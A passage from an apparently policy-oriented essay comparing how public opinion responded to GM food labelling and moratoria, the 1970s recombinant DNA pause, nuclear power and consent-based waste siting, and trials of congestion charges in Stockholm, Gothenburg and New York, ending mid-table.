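Vermont is the only state where a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food took effect. From 1 July 2016, the law required the words "produced with genetic engineering" or a similar phrase. A federal law overrode it later that month, but many packets kept the labels for months. Opponents had argued that the labels would act as a warning and frighten people. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested this with 7,871 survey responses collected in Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared.

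Kolodinsky and Lusk used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country over the same period. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most hostile, Vermont averaged 3.85 before the labels and 3.62 after, while the rest of the country went from 3.23 to 3.27. The gap therefore shrank by 0.28, from about 0.62 to 0.34. When they allowed each place its own trend over time, the estimated fall grew to 0.59. They divided that by Vermont's predicted score after labelling, 3.08, to get their headline figure of a 19 per cent drop in opposition.

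The 19 per cent is a change in an average score, not in the number of opponents. Because the lowest possible score is 1, percentage changes in it have little meaning. Dividing by 3.67, the score Vermont would have had without labels, gives 16 per cent, and the simpler estimate gives about 7 per cent.

The separate surveys also raise a doubt about how long the effect lasted:

| Average hostility, 1 to 5 | Mar 2014 | Mar 2015 | Mar 2016 | Nov 2016 | Mar 2017 |
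|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 3.74 | 3.78 | 4.01 | 3.47 | 3.72 |
| Rest of the United States | 3.19 | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.36 | 3.19 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap between the Vermont and national surveys had returned almost exactly to its level of three years earlier. Much of the estimated effect comes from one survey just before the labels appeared that found unusually high opposition and one just after that found unusually low opposition. The Vermont survey asked by telephone whether people opposed GM food, while the national one asked online how worried they were about it as a health hazard. Kolodinsky and Lusk rightly say that a constant difference between the questions cancels out, but answers to them may shift differently after the same news. Their evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that plain labels would cause alarm in a country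 already used to the food, but it is weaker evidence that labels reduce concern permanently.

Labels on genetically modified food gave Vermonters information about food they were already buying. In Europe, the labels came before the food, and shops responded by not selling it. The same measure can be followed by opposite outcomes depending on when it is introduced.

### Seven months in 1974

The earlier pause concerned recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms and growing the result in bacteria. Biologists worried that a gut bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert genes from animal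 viruses. The letter appeared before any public campaign had started, and scientists largely complied.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. They also agreed to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines. Advocates of a pause in training AI models have often cited Asilomar as a precedent.

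Scientists had settled among themselves how recombinant DNA research should proceed, but the question reopened in the summer of 1976, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and the city council asked for a halt to such work within the city. The council then appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a man with a heating-oil business, none of whom did this research. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead with safeguards beyond the NIH's, including a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February.

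The laboratory work continued, and Cambridge did not become a centre of opposition. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved there in 1982, and the city now has one of the world's densest clusters of such firms. Congress debated several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. These events show that protest and demands for new laws died down, but they do not show what residents thought.

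### Why the two pauses ended differently

Berg's letter raised the concern that modified bacteria could escape and cause disease, which experiments could help to resolve. As researchers gathered evidence that the usual laboratory strain was harmless, the NIH relaxed its rules. Britain's farm-scale evaluations settled a question about wildlife, but most people had other concerns. Participants in GM Nation? talked about long-term health, BSE and the power of multinational companies. The trials could not resolve any of these concerns, so their end gave opponents no reason to stop.

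Who made the decision also mattered. The Cambridge board could have recommended a ban and the council could have imposed one, so residents had reason to take the council's approval seriously. Ministers could ignore the opinions that GM Nation? gave them. In the EU, nobody could settle the question, because new approvals needed the support of many governments and any of them could reopen the argument at home. Several of the five governments that had asked for labelling and tracing rules banned the crops after getting them.

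A third plausible difference is the benefit to consumers. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria, which had an obvious benefit for diabetics. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. In MORI's survey, 34 per cent of Britons rated the benefit of GM food to themselves at zero. When a GM product did benefit shoppers, as the cheaper tomato paste had, many bought it.

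Exposure may also help explain why GM soya, which people ate, caused more anger than recombinant bacteria kept in the laboratory. American experience suggests that leaving the laboratory mattered. In April 1987 Advanced Genetic Sciences prepared to spray a Californian strawberry field with bacteria altered to protect plants from frost, in one of the first authorised outdoor releases. Activists broke in the night before and pulled up plants. Asilomar, held in the same state twelve years earlier, did not prevent this. But exposure alone doesn't explain the anger over soya, because British shoppers had eaten GM cheese and labelled tomato paste without much complaint. Lack of choice probably also contributed.

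Two cases cannot show which of these differences was decisive, because all of them favored the recombinant DNA pause. Biologists also paused before the public was angry, while European governments paused after support had fallen steeply, so some of the better outcome in 1975 may reflect an easier starting point.

### Gene-edited plants

Europe is now making a second attempt, with gene-edited crops. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules apply to gene-edited plants, which kept them off European farms. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants whose changes could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. Formal adoption was left for 2026, with the new rules to apply two years later. Seed packets for the exempt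 plants will carry a label, but food made from them will not. Plants with larger changes will stay under the GM rules.

Some opponents still use the old tactics. *How to eat an idea* reports that vandals have destroyed field trials of gene-edited plants in Italy since the government began allowing them again after two decades of a de facto ban. Its writer had earlier worked on a British trial of GM wheat that campaigners threatened to "decontaminate" in 2012.

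GM food seems to be on people's minds less than it was, but many are still suspicious of it when asked directly. In 2010, 66 per cent of Europeans told the EU's pollsters that they worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, only 27 per cent picked GM ingredients as one of their main food concerns, though they could choose no more than five from a list, so the figures are not directly comparable. When the Pew Research Center polled 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48 per cent said GM food was unsafe to eat and 13 per cent said it was safe. In the United States, where people had been eating it for more than two decades, 38 per cent called it unsafe and 27 per cent called it safe.

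The exemption will eventually give Europe something like the American rollout of 1996, with ingredients in shops that buyers cannot identify. If introducing the food quickly and without telling buyers brings acceptance, hostility should stay low once people are eating it. If Europeans were angry in 1996 because they had no choice, hostility should rise when they find out what they are eating. Surveys would have to begin before the first harvest to distinguish between these explanations.

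### What a pause can do

A pause gives people time to write rules and to answer a question they have agreed on. Biologists took seven months to write the first precautions for recombinant DNA, and Cambridge took about as long to complete its review. Europe took six years and wrote rules that still govern GM food. Judged by whether people used the time, both pauses did reasonably well.

It is less clear whether a pause reduces hostility. British crop destruction was already declining by 2003 and largely stopped when companies abandoned the market, leaving protesters few fields to attack. Protest fell, but nobody can measure the hostility that planting would have caused. Optimism about biotechnology recovered during the moratorium, but support for GM food did not.

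The only evidence that the pause itself hardened opinion against GM food is a two-week study of 77 people and a drop in support in most countries between 2002 and 2005, and neither had a comparison group. MORI's figures suggest indifference instead. The pause more likely preserved existing hostility, because Europeans kept hearing about GM food as a risk while hardly any of them had a useful GM product to buy.

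## Local consent: nuclear power and nuclear waste

Several countries have let towns refuse nuclear waste, as the Cambridge city council could refuse recombinant DNA research, but they have seldom let towns refuse reactors. Governments and utilities mostly decided where to build reactors and how fast, so the history of reactors is evidence about the pace of deployment. The history of waste sites is better evidence about consent, because some countries asked nearby residents for their agreement and others did not.

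### Fast builders and a country that voted to stop

France built its reactors quickly and without a vote. In March 1974, after the first oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large reactor programme, and the state utility brought 58 reactors into service, most of them by 1990. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, but later cancelled every reactor they ordered during the rest of the decade. Orders had collapsed before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, mainly because growth in electricity demand slowed and costs rose.

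Sweden was less cautious about nuclear power than its March 1980 vote to phase it out suggests. The ballot had no option to keep nuclear power permanently. Two of the three proposals, which took 58 per cent of the vote between them, let the utilities finish twelve reactors before phasing them out. The third, with 38.7 per cent, would have closed all reactors within ten years. The number of working reactors then doubled, from six in 1980 to twelve in 1985, which was more per head than France has ever had. *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017) describes how parliament set 2010 as the end date and then, in 2010, voted to allow new reactors instead. Six of the twelve reactors still run.

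Sweden and France both built nuclear plants quickly, but public hostility took different forms. France held no referendum, and its protests were more violent than Sweden's. Police killed a demonstrator at the Creys-Malville reactor site in 1977, and François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after years of local resistance. Austria built the most slowly of the three and rejected nuclear power most completely. It had built one reactor, and 50.5 per cent of voters chose in 1978 never to switch it on.

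### How long the effect of an accident lasts

Holmberg (2012), in *Fukushimaeffekten*, compared Swedish polls taken after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

| Accident | Swing against nuclear power within weeks (points) | Swing remaining after about six months (points) |
|---|---|---|
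| Three Mile Island | 8 | none |
| Chernobyl | 14 | 11 |
| Fukushima | 17 to 21 | 6 to 8 |

According to Holmberg (2011), in *Kärnkraftsopinionen pre-Fukushima*, opinion had recovered from Three Mile Island in time for the 1980 referendum, and the Chernobyl effect was over within a year and a half of the accident. He warns that the polls are not fully comparable, and the first figure for Chernobyl is an average of three polls that ranged from 9 to 22.

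The Fukushima accident had very different effects on public opinion abroad. The polling firm GlobeScan asked people in nine countries about nuclear power in 2005 and again in mid-2011. The share wanting to close reactors as soon as possible rose by 26 points in Germany but fell by 8 in Britain and 6 in the United States. Britain and Germany had about the same number of reactors and were equally far from Japan. In France, which had built reactors fastest and lived with them for decades, opposition to new ones still rose from 66 to 83 per cent, the BBC reported.

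In other British polls, support for new reactors fell by 9 points between November 2010 and June 2011, then rose by 16 by December, to above its level before the Fukushima accident. The American reaction to Three Mile Island did not fade. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of polls in 1994 and found that supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents until that accident, and that opponents were a clear majority by the mid-1980s. An accident at home probably does more lasting damage to public support than one abroad, although American reactors were also running far over budget in those years.

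### Prices, parties and the wording of the question

Sweden has the best long series of polls, from a yearly survey by the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg. The table's figures come from *Swedish Opinion on Nuclear Power 1986–2019* (Holmberg, 2021), except the 2025 result, which comes from *Ännu ett energival?* (Rönnerstrand, 2026). Respondents not shown in the table gave no opinion.

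| Swedes who wanted to (%) | 1986 | 1990 | 1998 | 2003 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2017 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase nuclear power out | 75 | 57 | 57 | 34 | 31 | 39 | 44 | 58 | 43 | 32 |
| Use it | 12 | 27 | 26 | 46 | 51 | 44 | 35 | 26 | 37 | 52 |

The apparent fall in support between 2009 and 2010 comes from a change in the question, which now mentioned replacing the country's ten reactors. Interviewers also asked the old question in 2010, and 52 per cent still wanted to use nuclear power. The fall in 2011 is real and fits a reaction to the Fukushima accident. But support kept falling until 2017, long after a short-lived reaction should have worn off.

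Energy prices are a plausible reason. Nordic wholesale electricity was unusually cheap in the middle of that decade, so closing reactors seemed to cost little. *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024* (Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman, 2025) reports that support rose from 40 per cent in 2021 to 54 per cent in 2022, when prices rose sharply before the election. Prices can't be the whole explanation, since support had already risen 11 points between 2017 and 2019. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also made energy security more urgent in 2022.

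Nuclear power has also become a partisan issue. Holmberg and Rönnerstrand (2025) point out in *Kärnkraftsopinionens ideologiska förankring* that Swedes on the left and right held much the same views on it in the 1970s. By 2025, 77 per cent of people on the right wanted to use nuclear power, compared with 35 per cent on the left.

American opinion on nuclear power shows a similar link with energy worries. In 2016, when petrol was cheap, a majority of Americans opposed nuclear energy for the first time in a Gallup series that began in 1994. By March 2025, 61 per cent favoured it, one point below the 2010 record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. Bisconti Research (2026) found that the more serious a problem people think energy is, the more they favour nuclear power. This is a correlation, and people who like nuclear power may talk about energy more.

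The latest figures are the friendliest in years:

- In the United States, 46 per cent wanted more emphasis on nuclear power in March 2026, the highest Gallup has recorded.
- Opposition to a reactor in the respondent's own area was 53 per cent in the same poll, down from 63 per cent in 2001, Gallup (2026) reports.
- In Finland, 66 per cent viewed nuclear power positively in April 2026 and 8 per cent negatively, in a poll for the industry body behind Finnish Energy's *Nuclear power remains popular in Finland* (2026).
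- In Sweden, Analysis Group's *Stable support for Swedish nuclear power* (2026), a release from a network with industry ties, puts support for building new reactors if needed at 56 per cent and support for closing the industry by political decision at 5 per cent.

The 5 per cent and the SOM survey's 32 per cent are both for Sweden in the same year. Most people in the 32 per cent probably want to run the existing reactors until they wear out, and the industry's question lets them count that as continued use. Neither number is wrong, but a company could cite whichever suited it.

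Build speed explains little about public support for nuclear power once accidents, prices and party loyalty are taken into account. Swedish support has ranged from 12 to 54 per cent since 1986, although Sweden finished building its reactors in 1985. French, American and Swedish utilities all built fast and met different reactions. Building fast may still have protected reactors from votes and laws, without making them more popular, by making them expensive to close. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, so closing them would cost French voters much more than rejecting nuclear power cost Austrians. Being "too big to ban" protected Uber in much the same way.

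### How consent-based siting works

Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Most countries with reactors plan to bury it in a deep geological repository, a set of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock. For decades, governments picked a site and then tried to persuade people living nearby. In consent-based siting, which Canada has used, a community agrees before the developer commits to a site.

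1. **Call for volunteers.** In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit body paid for by the companies that produce the waste, invited communities to learn about hosting a repository. Twenty-two came forward, and volunteering committed them to nothing.
2. **Studies.** Over the next decade the NWMO examined the rock and the social setting and dropped most of the candidates. World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process* describes how this left two areas, both in Ontario.
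3. **Local decisions.** Each community chose its own method. South Bruce, a farming municipality in southern Ontario, held a referendum in October 2024, and 51.2 per cent said yes. In Ignace, a small town in the north-west, 77.3 per cent said yes in a poll that BLG (2025), a law firm, describes. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the First Nation near the northern site, voted in November to go ahead.
4. **The right to withdraw.** A community could leave at any point until it signed a final agreement.
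5. **Licensing and construction.** The NWMO chose the northern site on 28 November 2024. Regulators can still refuse it, and their review could take seven to ten years, according to APTN News' *Northern Ontario site selected for nuclear waste underground repository*.

Finland's nuclear companies screened the whole country for a waste site from 1983 rather than asking for volunteers, and a 1987 law gave the host municipality an absolute veto. Sweden's waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in 1992 inviting interest. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, allowed preliminary studies and then held referendums, in which 71 and 54 per cent voted against going further. SKB left both and concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants.

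In 1983 the U.S. Department of Energy selected nine possible sites in six states for a nuclear waste repository, and in 1986 President Reagan approved three of them for detailed study, in Washington, Texas and Nevada. According to *Lesson 3*, the department's own teaching material, Congress was worried about delay and rising cost, and in 1987 it ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Work at the other sites had to stop within 90 days. The law let Nevada's governor object but let Congress overrule him. Governor Kenny Guinn objected in April 2002. The House overrode him by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39, and Congress's *Public Law 107-200* (2002) made the choice final that July.

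| Site | Local power | Local decision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto, Finland | Absolute municipal veto | Eurajoki council, 20 to 7 in favour (2000) | Built and licensed, no fuel buried yet |
| Forsmark, Sweden | Municipal veto, with a narrow government override | Östhammar council, 38 to 7 in favour (2020) | Under construction since January 2025 |
| Near Ignace, Canada | Withdrawal until a final agreement | Ignace 77.3 per cent in favour, Wabigoon Lake in favour (2024) | Not yet licensed |
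| West Cumbria, Britain | Borough and county councils could each withdraw | Two boroughs in favour, county 7 to 3 against (2013) | Search moved on, no site chosen |
| Yucca Mountain, United States | Governor's veto, which Congress could override | Vetoed and overridden (2002) | Exploratory tunnel only, abandoned |

eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that Finland's government granted the repository an operating licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began. The US Department of Energy applied for a licence for a repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, in 2008, but the Obama administration then halted the project, citing the state's opposition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2021). The United States still has nowhere to bury about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according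 to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

### Slowness or the right to refuse

The Finnish and Nevada projects were both slow, so slowness cannot explain why their outcomes differed. Congress chose Yucca Mountain 22 years before the project was halted. Much of Finland's long timetable went on technical checks, so it was not mainly a way of winning people over. Posiva, the Finnish waste company, applied for its operating licence in December 2021. The regulator began its review in May 2022 and was due to finish by the end of 2023, but took until August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

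In Nevada the long wait helped the opponents. In 1987 the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, the other two states on the list, while Nevada had little influence. By 2007 the Senate majority leader was Harry Reid, a Nevadan who had fought the project for twenty years. This matches the rival claim's prediction that people who have no way to refuse use the time to gain power.

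A commission that President Obama set up after the halt recommended consent-based siting in 2012. *Handle With Care* (2026), an editorial in the Canadian newspaper the Algoma News, says the commission concluded that the process, not the science, failed at Yucca Mountain. Nevada would dispute that the science was sound, since its objections include water seeping through the rock and the risk of earthquakes and volcanoes.

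Communities that have the right to refuse often use it, even where the process is slow and consultative. In 2008 Britain asked for volunteers to host a nuclear waste repository. Three councils came forward, Cumbria County Council and the boroughs of Allerdale and Copeland, which is home to the Sellafield nuclear complex. An Ipsos MORI poll in 2012 found 68 per cent of people in Copeland, and 53 per cent across Cumbria, in favour of continuing the search. On 30 January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against, which ended the process. County leaders complained, among other things, that the government had promised a right to withdraw but had not written it into law, so ministers could take it back.

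Ontario Power Generation had a similar experience with a separate repository for less-radioactive waste, next to the Bruce nuclear plant. After more than a decade of studies and hearings, it promised not to build without the agreement of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. In January 2020, 85 per cent of the nation's voters rejected the project, and the company gave up the site.

These cases were failures for the developers, but they are less clearly evidence against the claim that consent reduces hostility. When Malå voted no, SKB left and the local dispute ended. Residents near Kynnefjäll, a hill in western Sweden, had no veto over an earlier drilling programme, and they kept watch day and night from 1980 to 2000 to stop the drills. Both places were in Sweden and faced the same kind of project, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing Finland with Nevada. The comparison still covers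 only two places, and Malå's residents had invited the studies while Kynnefjäll's had not.

### Willing places select themselves

The high votes in favour at the successful sites are weak evidence that the process persuaded anyone. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear plants, and with them jobs, tax income and neighbours who worked there. SKB ended up in Östhammar partly because places without reactors had turned it down. If a developer asks enough communities and goes wherever the answer is yes, the final vote will be favourable even if no one has changed their mind. Showing that opinions changed would require surveying the same residents before the invitation and after the decision, including in the places that dropped out.

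Canada is a partial exception. Ignace is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest power reactor, yet support there was far higher than in South Bruce, which is close to the Bruce plant. Ignace had lost mining and forestry jobs and had more to gain. People who live near reactors may know more about them, but may also have good farmland to lose.

Public trust is the other usual explanation for the Nordic successes, but it needs qualifying, because Swedes do not especially trust their politicians. In 2025 only 38 per cent did, although 77 per cent were satisfied with how democracy worked, according to the SOM Institute's *Swedish trends 1986–2025* (2026). Swedes are also divided about waste. Rönnerstrand reports that 63 per cent think Sweden can store it safely for as long as it is dangerous, ranging from 40 per cent on the far left of his scale to 85 per cent on the far right. A repository can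 evidently go ahead while more than a third of the country doubts that the waste can be stored safely, provided that the host municipality agrees.

Two studies separate trust from the other reasons for accepting nuclear projects. For *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2013), Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed 790 Swiss people five months before Fukushima and again just after it. In their model, trust affects how people judge the benefits and risks, and those judgements determine acceptance. All four measures worsened after the accident, but the links between them barely changed, and perceived benefits still affected acceptance. This fits the polls, in which support rises when electricity is expensive. Following the same people is a strength of the study, but it shares a weakness with the mining studies, because the researchers assumed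 the direction of cause and effect.

The other study, Lennart Sjöberg's *Local Acceptance of a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository* (2004), surveyed four Swedish municipalities that were debating whether to let the waste company SKB continue. People's views were related to trust, their opinion of nuclear power in general, and the particular risks they saw in the waste. Someone who thinks the country needs its reactors has a reason to accept the waste even if she does not much trust the company. Payment does not always increase acceptance, however. In one Swiss study, an offer of money made residents less willing to host a repository.

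### After the doors open

The United States has one deep nuclear waste repository in operation, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant near Carlsbad, New Mexico, which has taken waste from nuclear weapons production since 1999. It provides rare evidence about what happens to public opinion once a repository is operating at full scale. Carlsbad, a mining town in decline, wanted the plant. New Mexico had no veto, but it sued in 1981 and won an agreement that required the federal government to consult the state.

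In *Reversing Nuclear Opposition* (2011), Hank Jenkins-Smith, Carol Silva and colleagues analysed 35 statewide surveys conducted from 1990 to 2001, before and after the site opened. Acceptance grew with each formal approval, and the opening had the largest effect. People living nearest the site accepted it more than those further away. These results support staged deployment, since each approval seems to have reassured people. They support the rival claim equally well, since the largest gain came after the dispute was settled. The study had no comparison state, so some of the rise may reflect a national trend.

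American officials are now testing a quicker way to get local consent. In 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which may combine fuel factories, reactors, data centres and the final disposal of used fuel. *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states and a promise of up to 50 billion dollars of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs per campus. In a few months, more states had volunteered than in the previous four decades. The department named five contenders in July. *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reports that by December those three states were starting to draft host agreements.

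If those agreements hold, the right to refuse and a large reward will look more important than slow deployment. But only governors have volunteered so far, and no county has voted. Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, reports that pairing the waste with new reactors is weakening resistance among politicians. That doesn't show how residents will react, and they don't yet know where the tunnels would go.

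Each of these processes also has to decide whose consent counts. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has long wanted the licensing to go ahead, while the rest of Nevada fought it. Copeland agreed but Cumbria refused. In Canada, Ignace and Wabigoon Lake agreed, but nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the nearby city of Dryden voted to oppose federal plans to fast-track the repository. Those plans could put the project under a new law that streamlines approvals. Dryden may have disliked the repository all along, but its complaint is about pace. After fourteen years of seeking consent, the government proposed to speed up the stage at which outsiders would have their say.

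Nobody has started burying spent fuel, so it remains unclear whether acceptance will last once burial begins. Posiva must still pass a final inspection at Olkiluoto and has not published a detailed schedule for the first canister.

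## Trials that can be reversed: road charges, smart meters and driverless cars

A reversible trial lets people judge a change after living with it. A city can test a road charge this way for seven months, which isn't possible with the burial of spent nuclear fuel. Road charging is a policy rather than a new machine, but it is worth studying here because pollsters in several cities asked about it before and after it began.

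A trial of a road charge might change minds in three ways. Drivers who expect chaos find out whether it happens, they settle into new routines that would be disruptive to abandon, and the end date gives them some reason to believe that they can still refuse the charge. Only the last effect depends on the trial being reversible, because a permanent charge would correct wrong forecasts and build habits just as well. A trial should therefore get credit only for changes in opinion beyond those a permanent charge would produce.

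### Stockholm's seven months

Stockholm held its trial of road charges despite a promise by the city's Social Democratic mayor, before the 2002 election, not to introduce tolls. After the election, the Green Party demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and got one. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that in the debate that followed, 39 per cent of newspaper articles on the charge were negative and 3 per cent positive. Opponents called for a referendum, confident of winning, but it was held after the trial.

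From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about one to two euros) each time they crossed into or out of Stockholm's inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent. The city then switched the charge off. In September 53 per cent voted to bring it back, and it returned in 2007.

Eliasson compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote. The percentages leave out those who didn't know.

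| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial agreed but not started | 43 |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34 |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53 |
| December 2007 | Charge permanent | 65 |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67 |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68 |

Opposition peaked just before the trial started, when two-thirds of people with an opinion were against, so the trial did nothing to lower the peak. It then fell by about half and stayed down for years, which looks like a reduction in backlash rather than a delay. Initial public support can't explain the fall, because the Greens forced the trial on a reluctant city. The first three surveys covered the whole county and the later ones only the city or its built-up surroundings, but this probably explains little of the fall, since Eliasson found that city residents were only about 3 points more favourable.

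Support rose by 19 points while the outcome was still open. This doesn't fit well with the idea, drawn from Laurin's experiments, that people resist a trial because it shows them the matter is undecided. Those experiments tested reactions to rules that nobody had yet lived under, so they fit much better with the fall in support from 43 to 34 per cent, when people in Stockholm were arguing about a charge that hadn't started.

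The 53 per cent also depends on whose votes are counted. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force, and including them produces a majority against. But only municipalities with centre-right councils and polls showing opposition held these votes, so the combined figure is no fairer.

### What the drivers noticed

Eliasson found little sign that support grew because people saw the queues shrink. Belief in the benefits rose a little when the charge began and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among those who paid the charge often, support rose from 15 to 53 per cent.

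People underestimated how much their behaviour had changed. Their answers implied that they had cut their car trips across the boundary by 5 to 10 per cent, but private trips had fallen by about 30 per cent. Some also forgot that their opinions had changed. In 2006, 29 per cent said that they had become more positive that year, but in 2007 only 13 per cent said that they had become more positive in 2006. Researchers who ask people only afterwards whether a trial made them more positive will therefore miss much of its effect.

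Eliasson's preferred explanation is that the debate became less moralised. Before the trial, one side called the charge a way to save the environment and the other called it an attack on motorists. The referendum settled the complaint about the broken promise, and the new centre-right government put the revenue towards a motorway tunnel, which showed drivers that they weren't the enemy. He admits this is partly speculation.

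### Gothenburg, without a trial

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013 without a trial. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) reports surveys in which residents' support rose from 33 per cent two months before the charge began to 50 per cent a year later. That 17-point rise is so close to Stockholm's 19 that the difference could easily be sampling error. On this comparison, Stockholm's trial added almost nothing to the effect of living with the charge.

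Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues (2016), in *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects*, summarise how the Gothenburg study divided up the change:

- Larger benefits than expected explained none of it, since belief in the benefits fell.
- Smaller harms than feared explained at most 9 per cent.
- Better public transport, paid for partly by the charge, explained 2 per cent.
- Shifts in related opinions, such as views on tax and the environment, explained about 11 per cent.
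- Status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists, accounted for more than two-thirds.

The last figure is what remained after the researchers subtracted everything they could measure, so it also includes the effect of any cause they missed. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached the same conclusion from four cities. Stockholm's referendum does not quite fit this conclusion. By polling day the charge had been suspended for about seven weeks, so a preference for the status quo should have favoured a no vote. Perhaps voters already thought of the charge as normal.

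Public support in the two cities later diverged. In a non-binding referendum in September 2014, a majority of Gothenburg voters (55 or 57 per cent, depending on the source) chose to abolish the charge. Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge in Gothenburg* explains that the council kept it because it had no other way to pay for a rail tunnel. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (2018) reports that support fell after the council raised the charge in 2015, and kept falling. In Stockholm, where every national party had promised to obey the referendum result and did, support passed 70 per cent in 2013.

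Stockholm and Gothenburg differ in how much the charge costs people. Public transport carries 77 per cent of commuting trips across Stockholm's boundary and 26 per cent of those across Gothenburg's, so many Gothenburg drivers had no good way to avoid paying. This makes it harder to conclude that a trial people can really end earns lasting goodwill and that overriding a vote destroys it, though the frustration effect would lead us to expect both.

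### When to vote, and when to leave it alone

Other evidence also suggests that experience increases support. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compares Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Stockholmers had once held much the same views as people in the other two cities, but were far more favourable after living with the charge. Edinburgh held its referendum before introducing a charge, and a clear majority rejected the proposal (Transport & Environment, *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*). A trial's main use may be political, because it gets a policy past its least popular point before anyone votes on it.

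The advantage of a reversible trial doesn't extend to releasing a technology in steps. Oslo opened its toll ring in 1990 and has altered it repeatedly. Franklin and colleagues report that opposition fell from 70 per cent before the ring opened to 52 per cent in 1998, then rose to 64 per cent by 2001, around the time of a price rise to fund public transport. The same thing happened with later revisions, and up to 2014 supporters never outnumbered opponents. In Stockholm, support dropped to 60 per cent in 2016, when the peak charge rose by 75 per cent and the scheme expanded to include the city's bypass.

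*Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* recommends a trial, but advises against starting with a simple scheme and planning to revise it. Each revision reopens the argument, which is consistent with the rival claim about staged deployment. As a small exception, support for charging on the bypass rose from 47 to 53 per cent once drivers were paying, even as support for the whole scheme fell.

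### New York's toll

Governor Kathy Hochul suspended New York's toll on driving into lower Manhattan in the summer of 2024, shortly before it was due to start. During the pause, 59 per cent of voters wanted her to stop it for good, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024). She revived it at a lower price after that November's election (Trotter, 2026, *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*). The toll began on 5 January 2025 at nine dollars.

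Siena College polled voters across the state several times. In December it asked whether they supported or opposed the toll, and later polls mostly asked whether the toll should be kept or ended.

| Siena poll | State, for | State, against | City, for | City, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 29 | 51 | 32 | 56 |
| March 2025 | 33 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| May 2025 | 39 | 41 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 37 | 44 | more for than against | – |

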